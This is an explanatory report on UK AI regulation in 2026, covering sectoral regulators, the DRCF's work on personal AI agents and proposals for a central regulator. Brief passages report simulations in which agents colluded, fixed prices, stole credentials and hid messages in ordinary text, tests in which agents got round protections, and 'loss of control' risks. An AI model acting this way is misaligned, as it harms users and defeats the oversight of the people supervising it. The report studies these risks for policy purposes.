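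Ofcom also has no power over legal disinformation, however much of it AI produces, unless it falls within the Act's definition of content harmful to children. Breeze knew of no other UK body that regulates it, but he said Parliament had considered such content when it passed the Act and decided to leave it out. A review of regulators' remits could quickly identify this gap, but closing it would reopen an argument about free speech that is hardly for regulators to settle among themselves.

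Stephenson contrasted healthcare, where the EHRC can work through established regulators, with social security, which she called less well regulated. Her example was an attempt by HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority, to find people claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of cases, she said, the claimant had not left permanently. Some had come home across the land border from Ireland, and others had never taken their flight. Bad travel data seems to have done at least as much damage as any algorithm. Still, an outside regulator that had to examine the system before it was used might have asked how the tax authority would know when somebody came back. The EHRC can challenge discrimination in such a system, but an error that affects families of every background equally is not obviously an equality matter.

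In finance, the problem is advice from companies that the FCA does not supervise. *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in July that Sheldon Mills, an executive director at the FCA, said Britain should consider whether to regulate general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Mills said that more than a quarter of UK consumers already trusted such tools for financial advice, often without realising that the usual protections do not apply. A customer has a clear route to complain if a regulated adviser recommends an unsuitable pension, but it is much less clear who is responsible if a chatbot does. Mills was also worried that financial firms depend on a small number of technology providers, so a failure at one could spread through the system.

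This suggestion comes from a senior figure at one of the best-equipped regulators. The FCA has long said it can deal with AI by holding financial firms responsible for what their systems do, but this approach does not work when no financial firm is involved.

The ICO reaches further up the AI supply chain than the other regulators because developers train models on personal data. But Malcolm accepted that there were open questions about foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products. For instance, people have a right to have their data deleted, but a developer cannot simply delete one person's data from a trained model, so the ICO has to decide whether filters or blocks are good enough. *AI agents* (Neely, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the ICO acknowledged that current training practices make it technically difficult to comply with data protection law, and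 said it was taking up the law's limits with the government.

### What the DRCF can and cannot do

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) is the main attempt to get existing regulators to work together. The ICO, Ofcom and the CMA started it in 2020, and the FCA joined later. The DRCF coordinates these four regulators but has no authority over them. Its 2025 *Call for Views* on AI agents notes that the forum "is not a standalone legal entity". It cannot order the ICO to share a file, settle a disagreement between the ICO and the CMA, or fine anyone. It relies on its members' own powers and their willingness to use them together.

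Most regulators are outside the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Of the 19 that received *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*, the January 2026 letter from the technology and business departments (DSIT and DBT), at least 15 are not members. The EHRC is not a member either, although it worked with the forum on a one-off project about fairness in AI. Breeze thought four members was "about right" because a larger group would be harder to coordinate. He may well be right about digital markets, where the four regulators' work constantly overlaps. But with only those members, the forum has least to offer in employment, policing and benefits, where the gaps are widest.

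Its best-known service was the AI and Digital Hub, a pilot that opened in April 2024. A firm with a question that crossed the remits of two or more members could get one informal answer instead of approaching each separately, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *DRCF launches Thematic Innovation Hub* (2025). This is useful to a start-up with no legal department, but the evidence of results is thin. When Sobel asked how far the DRCF had achieved its objectives, Breeze cited sharing knowledge, running the hub and holding a well-attended event in Westminster, but he didn't say how many firms it had helped or how many products they had changed.

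In October 2025 the DRCF moved on to a Thematic Innovation Hub, which takes one subject at a time, starting with AI agents. It asked firms to share their experiences so that it could see where they most needed clarity. The DRCF later reported that firms had said data protection rules took a long time to work through, especially for small firms and sole traders. Salesforce, a large software company that took part, praised the collaborative approach. Regulators probably learned something useful from these conversations, but they heard only from companies that had chosen to take part.

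### Personal AI agents as a test

A personal AI agent carries out tasks for its user, such as comparing prices, filling in forms and making purchases. It is a fair test of the DRCF because a single task can concern several member regulators. Suppose someone asks an agent to renew their car insurance. The agent reads their emails and driving history, which concerns the ICO, then recommends and buys a policy, which may concern the FCA. If it favours insurers that pay its developer, that concerns the CMA. Ofcom may also have an interest if the agent operates inside a social media or search service. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* says such systems expose gaps that "sector-based regulation was not built to address".

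The regulators published a study of likely risks, the DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI*, in March 2026, before such agents were common. According to Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026), the study described simulations in which agents fixed prices, colluded with one another, stole other users' credentials and hid messages in ordinary text. Simulations do not show how often this will happen in real markets, but some of the models used were already in commercial use.

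UK Finance, the trade body for banks, said in its *Response to call for views* (2025) that it was unclear how existing principles applied to AI agents, particularly who would be liable and how much human oversight firms needed. Yet it warned against "premature" guidance and asked for discussions instead. That is understandable for banks, which already have a supervisor to talk to, but it leaves consumers to find out who is liable after something has gone wrong.

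The DRCF's four regulators published their joint position, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on 30 October 2026. It sets out how existing law applies to personal agents, what each regulator is doing and how they will work together. On 16 November they wrote jointly to ministers with an update on this work and what they expected of firms bringing agents to market (DRCF, 2026). The letter went to the Chancellor, two other secretaries of state and the minister for AI, so responsibility is also divided within government.

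Some firms had approached the four regulators promptly and been helpful, but the regulators' joint letter complained that contact overall "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*). Contact can vary because a company can talk to one regulator and avoid another that might be less welcoming. The four could see this pattern by comparing notes, and a joint letter makes it harder for a company to play one off against another. This is real coordination, and it came quickly by the standards of regulation.

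But the regulators had to ask, because the ICO has no power to approve or refuse a new AI product before its launch, as Malcolm told the Joint Committee on Human Rights. Firms doing high-risk processing of personal data may have to consult the ICO first, but it has no veto. A forum without legal powers cannot give it one, though ministers could.

The individual members have more leverage. Neely wrote that the ICO had already made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about tests in which agents reportedly got round protections and reached outside systems. Stan's *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (2026) reports that ten leading developers had changed their data practices or promised to after earlier scrutiny by the ICO. The ICO issued no fines and made no findings that anyone had broken the law, and it still has to check that the companies keep their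 commitments. On 24 November the FCA followed with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. The FCA's expectations will carry most weight with the companies it authorises.

Cooperation works least well when an agent acts outside the areas DRCF members regulate. The same agent that renews the insurance could also apply for jobs or claim benefits for its user, and no member supervises recruitment or social security as a whole. A family can lose its income because of a wrong answer on a benefits form. Loosemore, who has worked on digital public services, knew of no published government position on agents that use public services on a citizen's behalf. He feared that if ministers waited, the technology companies would set the rules.

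## Would a central AI regulator do better, and what has the government chosen?

Peers, MPs and campaigners have proposed central bodies to deal with what the existing regulators miss, ranging from a small coordinator to a regulator that could keep a product off the market. The more a central body decides for itself, the more AI specialists it needs, and regulators find these specialists the hardest staff to recruit and keep.

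In 2020 the Committee on Standards in Public Life concluded that the UK did not need a new AI regulator, but that every existing regulator had to adapt to AI in its own sector, according to ITPro's *MPs claim AI 'doesn't need' a new regulator*. The committee endorsed a government plan to turn the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory unit, into an independent statutory body that would advise regulators, but ministers never carried it out.

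### The main designs

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023. It would have required ministers to create an AI Authority to check that regulators were taking account of AI, align their approaches, look for gaps in their responsibilities and monitor risks across the economy. Existing regulators would have kept their powers and cases. Businesses that developed or used AI would have had to appoint a responsible officer and let independent auditors accredited by the Authority examine their systems.

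The House of Lords passed the bill in May 2024, but it fell when Parliament closed for the general election. Lord Holmes reintroduced it in March 2025, and it lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in 2026. Bills from backbench peers rarely become law without government support.

The Authority would have needed relatively few specialists, because the auditors would have done most of the technical checking, but its staff would have needed enough knowledge to tell a competent auditor from a poor one. The Authority could have reported that nobody supervises AI in the workplace, but it could not have supervised it. *An Ethical AI Future*, by the cross-party think tank Policy Connect, proposes a stronger coordinator with its own regulatory authority. The coordinator would lead the DRCF and ensure that regulators had the resources for their work on AI, although in practice that would depend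 on the Treasury.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights went much further in its report of 14 September 2026, after ten hearings and more than 70 written submissions. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that many regulators deal with some of the harms from AI but that no single body coordinates them. It also objected that developers can pass liability to the businesses that use their systems, which are often less able to spot or prevent harm. It called for an AI bill and a single, independent regulator. In a summary published the same day, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee said the new body should:

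- be the central point of contact for people with concerns about AI
- monitor risks and harms
- set codes of practice and transparency requirements
- punish companies that break the rules.

The bill would sort AI systems by risk. Tools for shopping or planning a party would face light rules, while systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). The committee also wanted to ban some uses of AI, such as inferring people's emotions, as well as very powerful systems that risk causing widespread and serious harm, for instance by escaping human control. It suggested the European Union's AI Act as a starting point for developers' duties, although the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said no country yet had an approach fit for purpose.

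This plan would need more experts than any other. If employers, lenders and public bodies submitted 1,000 systems a year for approval, and each took one specialist three weeks, the regulator would need about 67 specialists for approvals alone, assuming each worked 45 weeks a year. That is slightly more than Ofcom's whole AI and machine learning team. The true number depends on how broadly Parliament defines "high risk". The ban on uncontrollable systems would need different experts, who can judge whether a model could evade its developer's control. Most of the government's experts on that question work at the AI Security Institute.

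The campaign group ControlAI would therefore make the Institute itself the regulator of the most advanced models. That would save years of recruitment, since the Institute already has more than 100 technical specialists. But developers currently give it access voluntarily. If the Institute could also punish them, they might share only what the law required, so the change would work only if Parliament gave it strong powers to demand access. The proposal also covers only the most advanced models, so it would do little about an ordinary hiring tool.

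Parliament could avoid creating a new body by giving existing regulators a statutory duty to apply common principles. Lord Harper, a Conservative former transport secretary, supported this middle course in a Lords debate in June 2026. The white paper had raised the same idea, but ministers had put it off. The duty would settle some regulators' doubts about their legal basis, but it would not give the EHRC more money or extend any regulator's remit to employment or benefits. Regulators would also need more specialists, which the duty by itself would not provide.

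### How well the arguments hold up

Small regulators have a strong case for pooling specialists, but a shared team does not need the power to fine anyone, and the hub that the Alan Turing Institute proposed in 2022 was not a regulator. In February 2026 the ICO, the EHRC and Ofcom told the Joint Committee that they too would prefer a coordinating body to a single "super-regulator", according to Computer Weekly. They have an interest in keeping their remits, but they also know best how much an AI case depends on the law and practice of a particular field.

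A single point of contact would help people who do not know where to complain. For example, a rejected job applicant may not know whether their problem concerns data protection, discrimination or neither. The new body could take the complaint and find out. But if it had to pass every case to the ICO or the EHRC, the applicant would still wait for a regulator with too few staff.

A central regulator could fill gaps in oversight only if Parliament gave it authority over the activities concerned. Parliament could instead give that authority to an existing body, such as the Fair Work Agency for AI at work. This might be quicker, and the agency would already know about employment. But the government would have to do the same for benefits, education and each later gap, whereas a regulator with a general remit could act on a new use of AI without waiting for a new law.

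The best reason for a central body is that it could oversee developers directly. If 200 banks, insurers and recruiters build products on the same model, it makes little sense for each of them, or each of their regulators, to test it separately for the same fault. Most could not test it properly anyway, because the developer holds the training data and detailed test results. One regulator with a right to that information could examine the model once and send its findings to the rest. Developers also see some advantage in common rules. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reports that executives from Meta and Microsoft told the Joint Committee they would welcome more consistent standards between countries.

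The objections are stronger if the central body also takes over regulating how AI is used. Its staff might understand a diagnostic model well but not know how a junior doctor will use it on a night shift. A recruitment company that already answers to three regulators would have a fourth. The new regulator would also compete for the same staff as everyone else, and the easiest to find would be those already working at Ofcom, the FCA and the ICO. It would then improve at the expense of the sectoral regulators, unless it trained people or recruited from industry as the AI Security Institute has done.

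A central AI regulator would also take years to set up. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, and the first main duties on companies took effect in March 2025, even though Ofcom already existed and had been preparing for the role. A new AI regulator would first need a law, a chief executive and an office. The delay is a good reason to give another body interim powers, but not to give up on creating the regulator. If ministers had started building one in 2023, it would probably be operating by now.

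### Medicines or electricity?

At the February 2026 hearing, Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, compared AI to the pharmaceutical industry, which does great good but can also do a lot of damage. "We would not dream of not having a specific medicines ...", she said, even though medicines also raise questions of privacy and human rights. The rival comparison was with electricity, which almost every business uses. The law deals with its dangers sector by sector, so one body handles a faulty kettle and another handles unsafe wiring on a building site.

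The comparison with medicines is most persuasive on timing. The MHRA examines a drug company's evidence before the drug goes on sale, whereas none of the three regulators at the hearing can refuse a new AI product. But a company applies to sell a drug for a particular condition at a particular dose, so the MHRA can weigh the benefits and harms for those patients. A general-purpose model has no single use to assess. It may write wedding speeches, screen job applicants and advise on pensions, and its developer may replace it within months. Prior approval suits a tool with one use, such as ranking job applicants, much better.

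Electricity is a closer match for AI's variety of uses, but it has its own regulator, Ofgem, which licenses the companies that generate and supply it. Other bodies deal with appliances and wiring. Medicines are regulated similarly, with the MHRA licensing drugs and other bodies overseeing the doctors who prescribe them. Both comparisons support having one regulator for the few companies that build the underlying AI models and sectoral regulators for the many uses.

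The Tony Blair Institute reached a similar view for different reasons. It thought the UK might eventually need a new regulator for cross-sector safety issues specific to the most advanced AI. It noted that, because the science of AI safety was still young, there was debate over whether to create one soon or wait for a later bill and perhaps give ministers interim powers.

### Labour's turn towards growth

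The new Labour government said in the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its planned laws, that it would seek to place requirements on developers of "the most powerful artificial intelligence models". More than two years later, it had not introduced a bill to do so.

The government's priorities had changed by January 2025. That month it published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the technology investor Matt Clifford had written at its request. The technology secretary, Kyle (2025), told the chair of the Commons science committee that the plan would "accelerate growth and improve living standards", and presented the government's work on safety and public trust as the foundation for this. The plan recommended money for regulators' AI skills, but also recommended that every regulator report each year on how it had helped AI to produce innovation and growth. It suggested that if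 regulators proved too cautious, ministers could consider a central body with a higher tolerance for risk, which could license trials of AI products that sector rules would otherwise prevent. This body's purpose would be nearly the opposite of that of the Joint Committee's.

Regulators in general were under the same pressure. In the same month as the plan, ministers replaced the chair of the CMA with a former head of Amazon's UK business as part of a drive to make regulation support growth. In 2024 ministers had asked regulators about risks and capability, but in the January 2026 letters to 19 regulators they asked how the regulators would support safe innovation. The government's Regulating for Growth Bill is part of the same programme, as its title suggests.

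Ministers reasoned that the UK will benefit from AI only if businesses and public services adopt it, and that slow or unclear regulation discourages them. This argument has some merit, since patients lose out if a hospital waits two years for permission to use a good diagnostic tool. Helping firms to comply can also prevent harm.

However, helping companies through a sandbox and investigating them require the same few specialists, so time spent on one task is unavailable for the other. A regulator that must report every year on its contribution to growth also has a reason to prefer the sandbox, because it can easily count approvals but not the harm that an investigation prevented. The focus had shifted from whether regulators could control AI to whether they could enable it before anyone had established that they had the staff to do either.

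### A new Prime Minister and a new emphasis on security

Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026 and broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had collected the regulators' strategic updates and run their capability fund. AI still rose in rank within government because Kanishka Narayan, who kept the AI brief, gained a seat at Cabinet, with a post split between the Cabinet Office and a new business department. Peers used an urgent question to press the new administration on its funding and strategy for AI and science (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*).

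In September Narayan told the Commons business committee that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He was more definite about security in his statement to Parliament on 12 October. Narayan (2026) said in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own products. He announced plans for responding to serious incidents caused by AI agents, and said he was considering how to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. An AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, reporting directly to the Prime Minister, would lead the wider work.

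Narayan said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that "we will legislate wherever necessary". He had in mind risks such as "loss of control", where an AI system evades human oversight. These risks come from the most capable models, and ministers were building the expertise to deal with them in central government.

### The cyber clause

The government tabled an AI amendment to the bill on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment would help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. The government would then consult industry and introduce secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under an act.

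The powers look much wider in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical account. Ministers could have AI companies inspected, test their systems, require developers to run their own tests and impose sanctions on those that refused. The clause would apply to companies anywhere in the world. If an energy supplier or data centre relied on an AI model, the law could cover both the model and its developer as a critical supplier, even if the developer had only released the model for anyone to download.

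This would give the government the power over developers that sectoral regulators lack, without creating an independent AI regulator. Existing regulators may still have to do some of the work, because 12 of them, including Ofcom and the ICO, share enforcement of the cyber security regime that the bill updates. If an energy regulator had to decide whether a model was a critical supplier, it would need to understand the model. The clause is also limited by the bill's focus on cyber security, so it could cover an AI agent that might shut down a water company's pumps but would not normally cover a biased hiring tool.

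Smith objected that Parliament would have very little time to examine such broad powers, since ministers had added them at the last main stage for amendments. Her complaint is fair, especially as much would depend on secondary legislation, which Parliament can usually accept or reject but not amend. She also warned that the UK depends on American and Chinese models and that regulation delays their arrival. She cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. The UK had no general AI law, so other rules or commercial choices must explain its figure. The difference of four percentage points roughly indicates how many more releases might be delayed or withheld under closer regulation, although the EU differs from the UK in other ways too.

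### The position in December 2026

The government has not answered the Joint Committee on Human Rights. Its reply was due by 14 November, and campaigners were still complaining that there was none when they posted Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) on 1 December. Privacy International, which gave evidence to the inquiry, also said the deadline had passed "with no commitments". Late replies are common, and ministers have so far neither accepted nor rejected a central regulator.

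*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, called for tougher treatment of developers. It identified ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety, including the lack of a statutory power to examine models before release, compulsory incident reporting and a power to halt dangerous systems. The committee pointed out that the AI Security Institute depends on companies' cooperation, which may fail when the institute and a developer assess a model differently. It wanted developers to have a legal duty to prevent harm, and thought that the government, which is accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts. The Joint Committee put more weight on independence from ministers, which matters most when the government is using the AI, as in policing or benefits.

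On 30 November Burnham told MPs that humans must remain in control of AI, and set out four principles for talks during the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he wanted control at every level, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. He had just received a letter from the AI Security Institute warning that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. He also said that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

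Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report on its use of AI. Independent checks are of little use if the company decides what the public may see. Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside the laboratories, but his principles do not specify who would employ them or whether a company could refuse them.
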